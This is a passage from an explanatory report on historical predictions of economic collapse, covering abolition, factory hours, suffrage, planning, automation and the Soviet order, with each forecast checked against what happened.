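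Dew's forecast about an emptied Virginia was never tested, because the freed people stayed. World History Encyclopedia's *T. R. Dew's A Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature* recounts that he also predicted freed slaves would not know how to earn a living and would turn to crime. That forecast failed. After 1865 most freed families kept farming, usually on land they rented for a share of the crop.

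In his 1858 speech *Cotton is King*, the South Carolina senator James Henry Hammond predicted that if the South supplied no cotton for three years, England would topple and take the whole civilised world with it, except the South. The Civil War tested this almost exactly. From 1861 the Confederates held cotton back and the Union navy blockaded their ports. By the end of 1862 around half a million people in the Lancashire cotton districts were living on relief. But mills bought more cotton from India, Egypt and Brazil, and England did not topple, while the South's economic order collapsed.

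Cotton production recovered within about a decade. Southern farmers picked about two million bales in 1866, less than half the record crop of 1859. They passed that record in the 1870s and harvested about ten million bales a year by the end of the century.

Southern incomes did much worse. The economist Richard Easterlin estimated that income per person in the South fell from 72 percent of the national average in 1860 to 51 percent in 1880, and was no higher in 1900. This was not simply the ruin that defenders of slavery had predicted, because the war had killed about a fifth of the South's white men of military age and destroyed railways, livestock and banks, while the rest of the country was industrialising fast. Some of the fall also came from freed people using their freedom to work less. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), estimated that the Black population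 worked about a third fewer hours per head after emancipation, largely because women and children spent less time in the fields.

Economic historians still disagree about whether cotton needed slavery. Francis (2022), in *Cotton and Slavery in Antebellum America*, quotes Gavin Wright, who thinks events after abolition are the best evidence that it didn't. Francis replies that cotton workers produced too little to attract free labour before the Civil War. Harvests after abolition don't fully settle this, because most freed people had no land, little education and few other jobs open to them. The harvests do show that the world could get its cotton without anyone owning the people who grew it.

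### Senior's last hour

In 1837 Nassau Senior, an Oxford professor of political economy, toured the Manchester mills and concluded that a ten-hour working day would be "utterly ruinous". In *Letters on the Factory Act*, he based this conclusion on the example of a manufacturer who invests £80,000 in a mill and machines and £20,000 in cotton, coal and wages. The mill runs for eleven and a half hours a day, or twenty-three half-hours, and sells £115,000 of goods a year. Each half-hour therefore accounts for £5,000 of annual sales.

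Senior then assigned the half-hours in order. The first twenty replace the £100,000, the next makes up for wear on the buildings and machines, and the last two produce the £10,000 of net profit. If Parliament cut the last hour, the whole profit would vanish.

Senior's mistake was to treat the mill's yearly spending on cotton, coal and wages as fixed. He wrote that the £20,000 turns from money into goods and back again in a little over two months, or about five times a year, so this spending comes to about £100,000 a year. But a mill that runs for less time uses less cotton and coal. It also pays less in wages, because almost all the workers, as Senior noted, earned by the piece. The table compares Senior's answer with one in which these costs fall in line with output.

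| £ a year | 11½-hour day | 10½-hour day, Senior | 10½-hour day, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 115,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Cotton, coal and wages | 100,000 | 100,000 | 91,300 |
| Wear and tear | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Net profit | 10,000 | 0 | 8,700 |

Losing an hour cuts profit by 13 percent, not 100 percent. DeLong (2018), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, calls the error a blunder. It is an odd one, because Senior added £2,600 of capital for extra materials and wages when he imagined a thirteen-hour day, but subtracted nothing for a shorter day.

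Senior's conclusion is less absurd if workers kept their full pay. If £40,000 of the £100,000 goes on wages and the employer pays the same for a ten-hour day as for eleven and a half hours, profit falls from £10,000 to about £2,800, so mill-owners had reason to worry. But that figure is right only if the shorter day doesn't raise hourly output or prices. Senior did expect higher prices, and argued that they would drive away foreign customers until English cotton manufacture became "mere matter of history".

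The mill-owners supplied the profit rate of 10 percent a year and could have understated it. Leonard Horner, the government's factory inspector for the district, thought they earned 15 percent. But according to Senior, Horner also believed a ten-hour day would be fatal, even though he had no mill to protect.

In 1847 Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act, which applied to women and to anyone under eighteen. Few mills could run without these workers. Some owners employed them in relays to keep the machines going, and in 1850 Parliament closed this loophole in exchange for a slightly longer week of 60 hours. British mills used about 610 million pounds of raw cotton in 1846 and more than a billion in 1860. Employment in cotton factories rose from about 330,000 in 1850 to about 450,000 in 1861, and cotton goods were still Britain's largest export in 1913.

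These figures don't prove that the law cost nothing. Railways, better machines and new markets in Asia all helped the industry, and it might have grown faster with longer hours. But any cost was too small to see in the totals, far less than the ruin Senior had predicted.

### Votes and property

In May 1842 the Chartists, who campaigned for votes for all men, brought Parliament a petition with more than three million signatures. Thomas Babington Macaulay, the historian and Whig politician, told the Commons that universal suffrage was "utterly incompatible with the very existence of civilisation". He argued that civilisation depended on secure property, and that a poor majority would elect a parliament that seized it. He predicted that investment would then stop, everyone would go hungry, and the best outcome after that would be a military dictator.

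In 1866 Robert Lowe, a Liberal, made a more practical case against a much smaller reform. He argued that trade unions had already taught working men to act together, and that with votes they would use that organisation against the country's institutions and property. Parliament roughly doubled the electorate the next year anyway. The new voters elected a Liberal government, which made Lowe chancellor of the exchequer, and by 1873 he had cut the income tax from sixpence in the pound to threepence.

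That was too early to settle the matter, since most British men gained the vote only in 1884, all men and many women in 1918, and the remaining women in 1928. Taxes on the rich did eventually rise, as Lowe had feared. The top rate of British income tax went from about 8 percent just before the First World War to just over 50 percent at the end of it. But most of that increase came before the people enfranchised in 1918 first went to the polls, so their votes did not cause it.

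In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries to try to separate the effect of votes from that of war. They found that wider suffrage by itself did little to raise top tax rates. France, for example, had universal male suffrage from 1848 but no general income tax until the First World War. Countries that raised mass armies for that war increased their top rates far more than countries that stayed out, even where both had democratic elections. Scheve and Stasavage think the reason was fairness. Once the state had conscripted ordinary men to fight, and some owners were profiting from the war, it became hard to argue against conscripting wealth as well.

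Besides raising top tax rates, governments can redistribute by taxing everyone and spending the money on schools and pensions, which helps the poor most. The economic historian Peter Lindert found in *Growing Public* (2004) that social spending grew earlier and faster where more people could vote. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015) that becoming a democracy eventually raises tax revenue as a share of GDP by around 16 percent, for example from 20 percent of GDP to about 23. They found no reliable effect on inequality. Lowe was right that poorer voters would want something from the state, but he greatly overestimated how much they would take.

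Britain came closest to Lowe's prediction after 1945, when a Labour government with a large majority took over coal, railways, steel and other industries, about a fifth of the economy. It compensated the owners and left most land, shops and factories in private hands, so the grade is adaptation only.

Macaulay also predicted, in an 1857 letter, that once the United States ran out of empty land, hungry voters would hand the country to either a dictator or plunderers, and he expected the plunder in the twentieth century. The mass unemployment of the 1930s was close to the situation he had in mind. Voters elected Franklin Roosevelt, who raised taxes on the rich, created federal pensions and stood for re-election every four years.

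Why didn't poor majorities take more? Many voters owned a little property or hoped to, and others cared more about religion, region or empire than about class. Workers also had reason to fear that owners would stop investing or move their money abroad, which is the very damage that Macaulay described. He seems to have assumed that voters wouldn't see it coming. (If elites widened the vote to avert revolution, as some scholars think, then the reform may even have protected property.)

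### Hayek's two forecasts

Friedrich Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom* in 1944, when many people in Britain hoped to keep wartime economic planning in peacetime. His main argument was narrower than the prediction people often remember the book for, that the welfare state would lead to dictatorship.

Hayek argued that central planning destroys political freedom, even if the planners begin as democrats. A single plan for the whole economy must settle how much each industry gets and whose needs come first. People in a free society don't agree about such things, so an elected parliament can't write the plan and hands the job to officials. The officials must then overrule everyone who objects, and the people willing to do that are often the worst.

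Hayek excluded a great deal from this warning. In the book, he accepted a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing, and state help with insurance against sickness and accidents. He also wrote that limits on working hours, which Senior had opposed, are "fully compatible with the preservation of competition".

Hayek's claim about full planning has held up fairly well. No country has combined comprehensive central planning with free elections for any length of time. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that planning turns a democracy into a dictatorship, as Hayek described, because the planned economies of the twentieth century mostly began with a revolution or an invasion.

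The popular version of Hayek's argument, that welfare programmes lead step by step to tyranny, has failed. Social spending has more than doubled as a share of rich countries' GDP since 1960, and France, one of the biggest spenders, still changes its government by election. In 1947 Britain's Labour government revived a wartime power to direct people into jobs, which looked like the start of that process, but it hardly used the power and gave it up in 1950.

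Scholars disagree about how responsible Hayek was for the popular version. The economists Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail argue that he thought piecemeal intervention would lead to full planning, while Bruce Caldwell, who edited his collected works, reads the book as a warning only about planning. Hayek's prefaces support both sides. In 1956 he wrote that six years of Labour rule had not produced anything like a totalitarian state, but added that the real damage was a slow change in people's character, over perhaps a generation or two. In 1976 he denied having said that every step towards socialism must end in totalitarianism. Two generations from 1945 ended around 2000, so even the slow version should have happened by now.

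### Jeopardy and its mirror image

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman found that many of these warnings share an argument, which he called the jeopardy thesis. The argument is that a reform may be desirable in itself but will destroy something more valuable that people already have. Lowe said that democracy would endanger liberty, and others later said that the welfare state would endanger both democracy and liberty. Hirschman accepted that such arguments can be true, since reforms can do real damage, but he complained that people make them out of habit, whatever the evidence in the particular case.

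Opponents often had money at stake, and predicting ruin could win them better terms. The government first proposed to lend the West Indian planters £15 million, but Parliament eventually gave them £20 million. Griffith Hughes reports that Jamaican owners received an average of just under £20 for each slave, against a market price of just under £45. The slaves received nothing. When Parliament later opened the British market to foreign sugar, planters again predicted ruin, and ministers agreed to lower the protective duties gradually over six years. Alarm wasn't the only reason for the £20 million, though. The historian William Green, whom Griffith Hughes cites, thinks members of Parliament wanted to protect the principle that the state must pay for property it takes.

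People with a financial interest in a warning can still believe it. Planters who cut back their planting lost money by acting on their own forecast, which people who are bluffing rarely do. Horner had the same fears as Senior, though he didn't share in the mill-owners' profits.

Opposition also changed the reforms. Parliament gave the planters compensation and four years of apprenticeship, left men out of the Ten Hours Act, and took almost a century to get from the first widening of the vote in 1832 to equal suffrage. Opponents can fairly say that their forecasts were about harsher measures than the ones that passed. Antigua offers a partial check, because it refused apprenticeship and freed everyone at once in 1834. Its sugar exports rose by a quarter. But freed people there had almost no land to move to, so this is weak evidence of what sudden freedom would have done to Jamaica's estates.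 In the American South, emancipation was sudden and came without compensation, and the region's relative income fell sharply, but the war makes it impossible to say how much the manner of emancipation mattered.

Hirschman warned that reformers raise alarms too. They reverse the jeopardy thesis by claiming that disaster will follow unless a reform passes, and they also tend to assume that each new reform can only strengthen the earlier ones. Macaulay raised alarms both for and against extending the vote. He first urged Parliament to give votes to the middle class or face revolution, saying "Reform, that you may preserve." Eleven years later, he told Parliament that votes for all men would end civilisation.

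Parliament passed that reform in 1832, so nobody can say whether refusing it would have led to revolution. The Chartists' supporters gave similar warnings, which were tested when Parliament rejected the 1842 petition by 287 votes to 49. Strikes spread across the industrial north that summer and troops fired on crowds, but there was no revolution, and most working men waited another forty years for the vote.

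## Did machines end paid work as predicted?

Predictions that machinery would end wages, prices or markets are harder to test than predictions about freeing the slaves or shortening the mill day, because Parliament made those reforms on known dates, while machines spread over decades. Forecasters could usually say that the change needed more time. But some gave dates, and nearly all described a mechanism clearly enough to check.

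### Ricardo's machine

In 1821 the English economist David Ricardo withdrew his long-held opinion that labour-saving machines benefited everyone. He had reasoned that a capitalist who needed fewer people to make stockings would employ the rest making something else. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he gave an example in which the capitalist doesn't re-employ those workers.

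A capitalist has £7,000 of buildings and tools and £13,000 of food and other necessaries to pay workers. Each year the workers produce £15,000 of necessaries. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit, a 10 percent return on the whole £20,000, and has £13,000 left for next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine.

| £ | Ordinary year | Year spent building the machine | Year after |
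|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at the start | 7,000 | 7,000 | 14,500 |
| Wages | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | 15,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Profit | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In Ricardo's example, half of a capitalist's workers spend a year building a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce only £7,500 of necessaries. The capitalist takes his usual £2,000 from the necessaries, which leaves £5,500 for wages. He is as rich as before and earns the same profit, but he can employ fewer than half as many people. Ricardo concluded that workers were not prejudiced or mistaken in believing that machinery often harmed them.

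Ricardo expected demand for labour to keep growing, though more slowly than capital. He did not conclude that machines would end wages, or that governments should discourage machinery. His example assumes a sudden invention that the capitalist pays for with money that would otherwise go to wages. In practice, he thought, inventions came gradually and were mostly funded by new savings. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more and eventually hire people back, and a country that rejected machines would only drive its capital abroad.

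Ricardo showed only that machinery could harm workers, so his chapter can't be graded as a forecast of rupture. British history fits both halves of the chapter. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and hardly any by the 1860s, and their pay collapsed long before the trade disappeared. But the population nearly doubled between 1821 and 1871, most people found work, and average wages eventually rose, though too late to do much for weavers who were already forty in 1830.

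### The collapse due around 1943

Technocracy was an American movement that wanted engineers to run the economy. According to the economist Thayer Watkins, it was a sensation for about six months in 1932–33, when roughly a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Its leader, Howard Scott, talked like a great engineer, but Time's *Science* reported that he had run a small business selling paint and floor polish.

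Graphic Arts Corporation's *The Technocrats' Magazine* (1933) explains how the collapse was supposed to happen. A manufacturer borrows to build a factory and has to pay interest. When sales slow, he cuts costs by installing machines and dismissing workers. The dismissed workers can't buy his goods, so sales fall further and he cuts again. In the end he goes bankrupt, the bank that holds his shares fails, its depositors lose their savings, and the firms that sold to them fail too.

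The Technocrats blamed prices and money rather than private ownership, so they expected socialism to fail in the same way. They wanted to replace money with energy certificates that would expire if unspent. The magazine promised every family $20,000 a year if each man worked a little over 600 hours a year, which averages less than Keynes's fifteen-hour week. The country had about 30 million households, so this would have cost around $600 billion a year, nearly six times everything Americans produced in 1929.

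Unlike most people who predicted collapse, the Technocrats gave numbers. The magazine warned that 30 million people might be out of work in 1933. In a speech that July, reprinted in Technocracy Inc.'s *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott*, Scott put unemployment at 15 million and said it would soon reach 20 million. Time reported his claim that every future depression would be worse than the last. Temple's *Technocracy* (1944) quotes a prediction from a 1938 pamphlet that the price system would reach its limits "around 1943".

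Unemployment peaked at about 13 million in 1933 and was under 2 percent in 1943. By then the average factory week had grown from 38 hours to about 45, and wages were rising. The government had frozen most prices and was rationing meat, petrol and shoes, but it did so to fight a war, and the controls were mostly gone by the end of 1946. No American slump since has been nearly as severe as the one Scott was living through. The forecast's grade is "adaptation only".

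Scott was wrong partly because he counted the workers a machine replaced and ignored the ones it needed. Temple, a hostile but careful critic, describes a machine that laid eight miles of road a day with a crew of two, but also needed some thirty-five trucks to supply it and a large gang of labourers to build the feeder lanes. Scott's bigger mistake was to assume that lost spending could never return. Wartime orders brought it back within a few years, and the factories hired people to work alongside the same machines.

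### The Triple Revolution

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued in a March memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the socialist writer Michael Harrington and the student activist Tom Hayden. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

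The signatories argued that cybernation could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Because most people needed a job to buy goods, they expected output to go unsold and poverty to spread as machines replaced workers. Their evidence was that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent and was about 30 percent among Black teenagers. They credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

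The memorandum's signatories wanted the government to give every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked. For the transition, they proposed public works, cheap housing, more teachers, higher taxes on excess profits, and licences to control how fast firms automated. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, thought these transitional measures belonged to the old economy of scarcity. The memorandum called the industrial system "no longer viable" but didn't quite say that capitalism would break down. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) did draw that conclusion.

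Congress was worried too, and that August it created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, made up of business leaders, union leaders and academics. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make jobs obsolete, saying that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Its main argument was that if output per hour grows by 3 percent a year, the labour force grows by 1.5 percent and working hours fall by half a percent, output has to grow by about 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4 percent a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth averaged a little over 4.5 percent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965.

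The best evidence against the signatories' view concerned people with little schooling, who they thought would never again be able to compete with machines. In 1965 unemployment among workers with eight years of school or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while for college graduates it barely moved. This fits the explanation that employers had been choosing the best-qualified of many applicants, and it is hard to explain if the jobs had disappeared.

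The memorandum's short-term forecasts failed quickly. Unemployment was 3.8 percent when the commission reported (Conversable Economist, 2014) and 3.5 percent in 1969. Private firms, which had supposedly almost stopped creating jobs, added nearly ten million in the five years to 1969. Officials began to worry about inflation, the opposite problem from a glut of goods that nobody could afford.

The memorandum's signatories had one decent excuse, because they had warned that military and space spending was propping up employment, and the Vietnam War then increased military spending. But by 1979 military spending had fallen to about 5 percent of GDP, and almost 30 million more Americans had jobs than in 1964. Average hours per worker have fallen by less than a tenth since 1964. The optimists' record is weakest on wages, because ordinary workers' hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, peaked around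 1973 and was lower in 1995.

The commission's own forecast was fairly accurate. It projected 88.7 million people in work in 1975, assuming 3 percent unemployment. The actual figure was about 86 million, in a bad recession with unemployment above 8 percent. The commission also recommended a minimum income and public jobs for people who couldn't find other work, so the two sides agreed more about the remedies than about the problem.

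### Rifkin's workerless world

The American writer Jeremy Rifkin revived the forecast in *The End of Work* (1995). Farm workers had moved into factories, and factory workers into services. Rifkin argued that computers were now replacing people in all three sectors, and that the new "knowledge" industries would employ only a small elite. He expected blue-collar factory workers to almost disappear within about 25 years. He proposed a shorter working week and public pay for community work.

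Rifkin correctly predicted which jobs would decline, but he was wrong that nothing would replace them. American manufacturing fell from about 17 million jobs in 1995 to under 13 million in 2019, although Chinese imports explain part of the fall. Worldwide, roughly one worker in seven was still in manufacturing in 2019. Total American payrolls grew from about 117 million to 151 million between 1995 and 2019, and hours hardly changed. Low-paid workers got their best raises in decades just after his book came out.

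### Free copies

In *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014), Rifkin turned from wages to prices. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, such as one more download of a song. Competition pushes prices down towards marginal cost, so Rifkin argued that profit is close to zero when marginal cost is. He expected cheap renewable energy and 3D printing to bring the marginal cost of physical goods close to zero too, and shared, non-profit production to overtake capitalist markets by about 2050. The British journalist Paul Mason made a similar case in *PostCapitalism* (2015), adding that automation was weakening the link between work and wages, and that companies such as Apple were keeping prices from collapsing only by acting as monopolies.

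Some markets did shrink as predicted. Wikipedia's volunteers largely destroyed the business of selling encyclopaedias, and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stopped printing in 2012. Recorded music is a better test, because copying became free and people kept wanting new songs. Worldwide revenue fell from about $22 billion in 1999 to about $13 billion in 2014, when Rifkin was writing. It then recovered to almost $30 billion by 2024, without adjusting for inflation, because listeners took out subscriptions.

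The recovery points to a gap in the argument. Suppose a film costs £100 million to make and a penny to copy. If the studio sells copies for a penny, it never gets its £100 million back, so it has to charge more or not make the film. Copyright lets it charge more. Mason saw this and regarded such monopolies as a desperate defence, but governments have granted them for three centuries and show little sign of stopping. Most household spending also goes on goods and services such as housing, food, transport and medical care, which nobody can copy for free. Rifkin's date is still a generation away, so his forecast remains open, and Mason's has no firm deadline.

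### New jobs and bigger markets

Ricardo's chapter partly explains why work kept coming back. He imagines a machine that lets the same workers make four times as many stockings. If people buy only twice as many, half the stocking makers lose their jobs. If lower prices made people buy six times as many, employers would need 50 percent more workers. The economist James Bessen found this second outcome in American weaving. Machines cut the labour needed to make a yard of cloth by 98 percent during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers grew, because most people had owned very few clothes and bought far more when cloth became cheap. Once people had enough clothes, further improvements cut jobs.

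Workers displaced from one trade need another, and many of the later trades were new. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues compared the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau has updated each decade. They estimated that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of work that had no title in 1940. Additions to the lists include mental-health counsellor, wind turbine technician and sommelier. This method can count old work as new, since waiters were recommending wine long before the Bureau listed sommeliers. But some of the work was new, because nobody in 1940 was writing software or repairing wind turbines for a power company.

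New work doesn't appear at a fixed rate, and it can fall behind the work that automation removes. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) estimates that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced American demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year and new tasks added back 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017 the loss rose to 0.70 percent and the gain fell to 0.35 percent. The paper infers these figures from changes in labour's share of each industry's income, so they are rough. But they suggest that Rifkin's argument was getting stronger in the period he picked, even though employment kept growing.

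### What happened to the horses

Wassily Leontief, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, thought the commission had avoided the real question. In his review of its report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, he used horses as an analogy. The United States had about twenty million horses in 1910. The average farm animal's working year fell from 1,846 hours in 1890 to 1,638 in 1920, and each horse was eating more oats. Leontief imagined a National (Horse) Commission in 1907 that projected steady growth in horse employment from these trends.

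After the car, the lorry and the tractor arrived, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell to about three million by 1960. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable*, Leontief (1979) pointed out that productivity figures can be misleading during such a change. If a farm harvests 100 tons with ten horses and later harvests 100 tons with two horses and a tractor, output per horse has risen fivefold, even if the owner is about to sell the remaining two.

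Ricardo had described the reverse case, in which horses replace men. In his chapter, a farmer with a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them would support horses that produce more, so he replaces the men. In both cases, the owner compares what a worker produces with what the worker costs to keep. A tractor burns fuel only when it runs, but a horse eats every day, and around 1915 about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Once a horse's work was worth less than its keep, owners stopped breeding replacements.

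Growing demand and new kinds of work saved human workers, but neither helped horses. Demand for transport and farm produce grew enormously, but engines met it. Horses could provide only muscle power, so they couldn't do the new kinds of work the car created in garages, petrol stations and road gangs, all of which needed hands or speech.

For workers to be replaced as horses were, machines would have to do nearly everything that employers pay for, including new tasks as they appear. If machines can't do even a few valuable things, displaced workers can crowd into those, although perhaps at low pay. The machines would also have to be cheap and plentiful. Economists often answer Leontief with comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still find work. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of typing costs the lawyer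 an hour of legal fees. By this principle, there will be some work for people as long as machines are scarce, but it may not pay enough to live on. Horses' labour still had some value in 1950, but less than the price of their feed. Similarly, if a machine costs £2 an hour and does five hours of a person's work in that time, no employer will pay the person more than 40p an hour.

For machines to end paid work, customers would also have to stop caring whether a person does it. Leontief noted that racetracks employed more horses than ever, because people specifically wanted to watch horses. Many people may also want a human nurse or priest, but racing never came close to replacing the work horses lost on farms.

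Leontief's reason for hope was political. Horses had no votes, and he remarked that a horse with shares or valuable land would have prospered long after the draught animals lost their jobs. He thought that human beings would "under no circumstances" be allowed to suffer the same fate. The outcome would then depend on who owns the machines and how voters divide what they produce. Such an economy could keep private property and prices even if most adults no longer lived by selling their labour. Under this report's grades, that would count as transformation. The farms that replaced horses are a small precedent, since they went on selling grain for profit.

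Leontief became gloomier in the 1980s. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes his 1982 prediction that human labour would not remain the principal factor of production. Writing in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he said its role would decrease as the horse's had. He gave no date. American employment has since grown by about 60 million, while labour's share of income has fallen by several percentage points, so labour's role has declined as he predicted, but so far by much less.

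### Wrong, or only early?

A forecast that named a period and missed it is wrong, though supporters of these forecasts often say they were early. Work's New Age (2014), a blog on employment, says the Triple Revolution memorandum was early and adds that there is no good reason to expect full employment again this century. Five years later, American unemployment was 3.5 percent. Anyone who still believes that machines will end paid work should make a new forecast with a new date.

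The mechanism behind the forecast may still deserve a second look, and the test is whether it was already operating when the forecaster said it was. "The Triple Revolution" (1964) predicted that output per hour would grow faster and faster. Instead, growth slowed from nearly 3 percent a year before 1973 to about half that over the next two decades, which is very hard to reconcile with machines replacing workers on a large scale. On that evidence, the forecast was wrong about its own time, whatever happens later. It was right that some people were giving up looking for work. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 outside the labour force has risen from about 3 percent then to about 11 percent now, for reasons that economists still dispute. In the total labour force figures, women's entry into paid work more than offset this decline among men.

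The recent Free Systems essay *The Cybernation Revolution* calls the signatories "SUPER wrong" but admits that AI coding tools feel different. The history of the horse is a reason not to dismiss that feeling just because earlier alarms were false. Railways spread across the United States from the 1830s, and a prediction then that steam would make horses useless would have seemed wrong for seventy years. The number of horses and mules grew more than fivefold between 1840 and 1910, because trains delivered goods to stations and horses hauled them the rest of the way. Leontief's imaginary commission could have learned almost nothing about the tractor from those seventy years of rising employment. It would have learned more by listing the jobs that horses still did and asking which of them an engine could not yet do for less than the cost of feeding a horse.

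## Which economic orders did break, and who foresaw it?

Economic orders do sometimes break, even though many forecasts of their breakdown have failed. In the twentieth century, governments replaced the basic rules of the economy in countries with a combined population of around a billion, and in much of eastern Europe they did so twice.

| Rupture | What ended | How fast | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
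| Russia from 1917 | Private ownership of land, banks and large industry | Eight months | Defeats and shortages in the First World War |
| Eastern Europe after 1945 | Private ownership of banks, industry and, in most countries, farms | About four years for industry, up to fifteen for farms | Soviet occupation, in most countries |
| China from 1949 | Landlords' estates, then private firms and family farms | About seven years | Communist victory in a civil war |
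| Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, 1989–91 | Central planning and state ownership of nearly all firms | A few years for planning, longer for ownership | Soviet leaders stopped defending the order by force |

### Durnovo's warning to the tsar

The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and had taken over land, banks and large industry by the following June. In 1921 Lenin let peasants and small traders sell for profit again. Stalin ended this policy in the late 1920s and forced most peasants into collective farms, and millions starved.

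Pyotr Durnovo, a reactionary former Russian interior minister who had helped crush the revolution of 1905, made one of the best forecasts of any rupture. Durnovo (1914), in *Peter Durnovo memorandum to Emperor Nicholas II of Russia*, written that February, advised the tsar not to fight Germany. He expected war to bring defeats and shortages, for which parliament would blame the government. Agitators would then promise the landlords' land to the peasants and the factories' profits to the workers. The army would be too demoralised to restore order, because it would have lost its most dependable men and the peasants left in it would want land themselves. The liberals who had started the protests would have no following to help stop them. Russians would divide up the land, then all other property, and the country would fall into an anarchy whose outcome nobody could foresee.

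Most of this happened within four years. Durnovo also correctly named the main powers on each side and thought Italy might join the war against Germany, as it did in 1915. His forecast was conditional, but he stated the condition beforehand, so for Russia he earns the top grade, "rupture as forecast".

He did worse outside Russia. He thought Britain was hardly capable of a large role in a land war, and it sent millions of soldiers. He also predicted that a defeated Germany would suffer a social revolution no milder than Russia's. Germans did overthrow their emperor in 1918, but owners kept their factories and estates, so that part was a false alarm. (The memorandum is accurate enough that some readers have suspected a later forgery. The émigré writer Mark Aldanov looked into the question and judged it genuine.)

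People much closer to the revolution did not foresee it. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) recounts that early in 1917 Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious". The tsarina blamed young hooligans and thought colder weather would have kept them at home.

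### Civil war and occupation

China's Communists took land from landlords in the early 1950s and killed perhaps a million or more of them. By the end of 1956, nearly all farm households belonged to collectives, and private industry had almost disappeared. Some people foresaw the Communist victory. John Paton Davies, an American diplomat in China, wrote in November 1944 that the country's future belonged to the Communists rather than to its ruler, Chiang Kai-shek. Mao Zedong estimated that winning would take about five years from July 1946, and it took a little over three.

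The Soviet army decided which economic order eastern Europe would have. According to the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas, Stalin said in April 1945 that whoever occupied a territory would impose his own social system on it. Between 1945 and 1949, communist governments took over most industry from Poland to Bulgaria. Austria was an exception. The Soviet army occupied part of it for ten years, but the country had a market economy when the army left.

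Forecasters in these cases mainly had to predict who would win, because the winners had announced their economic programme long before. Davies and Stalin could do this without a theory of private property's internal weaknesses.

### Mises on prices

A few years into Bolshevik rule, the Austrian economist Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that the new order couldn't work. He accepted that people under socialism might still swap cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods could have prices. But if the state owned every mine and mill, he reasoned, nobody would buy or sell steel or machine tools. These goods would then have no prices, so planners couldn't tell which way of making something was cheapest.

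Mises used a railway as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners can build a line through a hill or around it. The tunnel needs 2,000 tons of steel and 500,000 hours of work, while the longer route needs 6,000 tons and 300,000 hours. If a ton of steel is worth 20 hours of work, the tunnel takes the equivalent of 540,000 hours and the longer route 420,000. If a ton is worth 100 hours, the totals are 700,000 and 900,000. The planners know all the physical quantities, but they can't choose without a price for steel.

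Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. Hayek objected that managers would have little reason to report their costs honestly, and that checking on them would take a huge number of officials. Soviet experience mostly supported Hayek. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev writes that the state set 22 million prices, and that by its own figures 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from its shops.

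Mises gave no date and did not predict that a socialist government would fall. He thought that habits left over from the market might delay a complete breakdown for a time. In *Why a Socialist Economy is “Impossible”*, Salerno insists that Mises meant socialism was literally impossible, not just inefficient. On that reading, six decades of Soviet planning, which produced steel, hydrogen bombs and space rockets, are strong evidence against his claim.

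A defender of Mises can answer that Soviet planners copied prices and techniques from market economies. Mises had noted that state firms can do this when private firms surround them. But then his claim could be tested only in a socialist world with no markets left to copy. The milder claim, that planners without market prices waste a great deal, has held up well, but it doesn't explain why the waste became fatal in 1989 rather than 1969.

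### Who foresaw the Soviet collapse?

Communist governments fell across eastern Europe in the second half of 1989. Poland freed most prices on 1 January 1990, and Russia did the same two years later, days after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russian output fell by about 40 percent over the 1990s.

Kramer's *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* says that in the mid-1980s no one expected eastern Europe's regimes to fall peacefully before the end of the decade. Berfrois' *The Greatest of Surprises*, first published in Foreign Policy, says the same of Western experts and politicians but makes one exception among Soviet dissidents.

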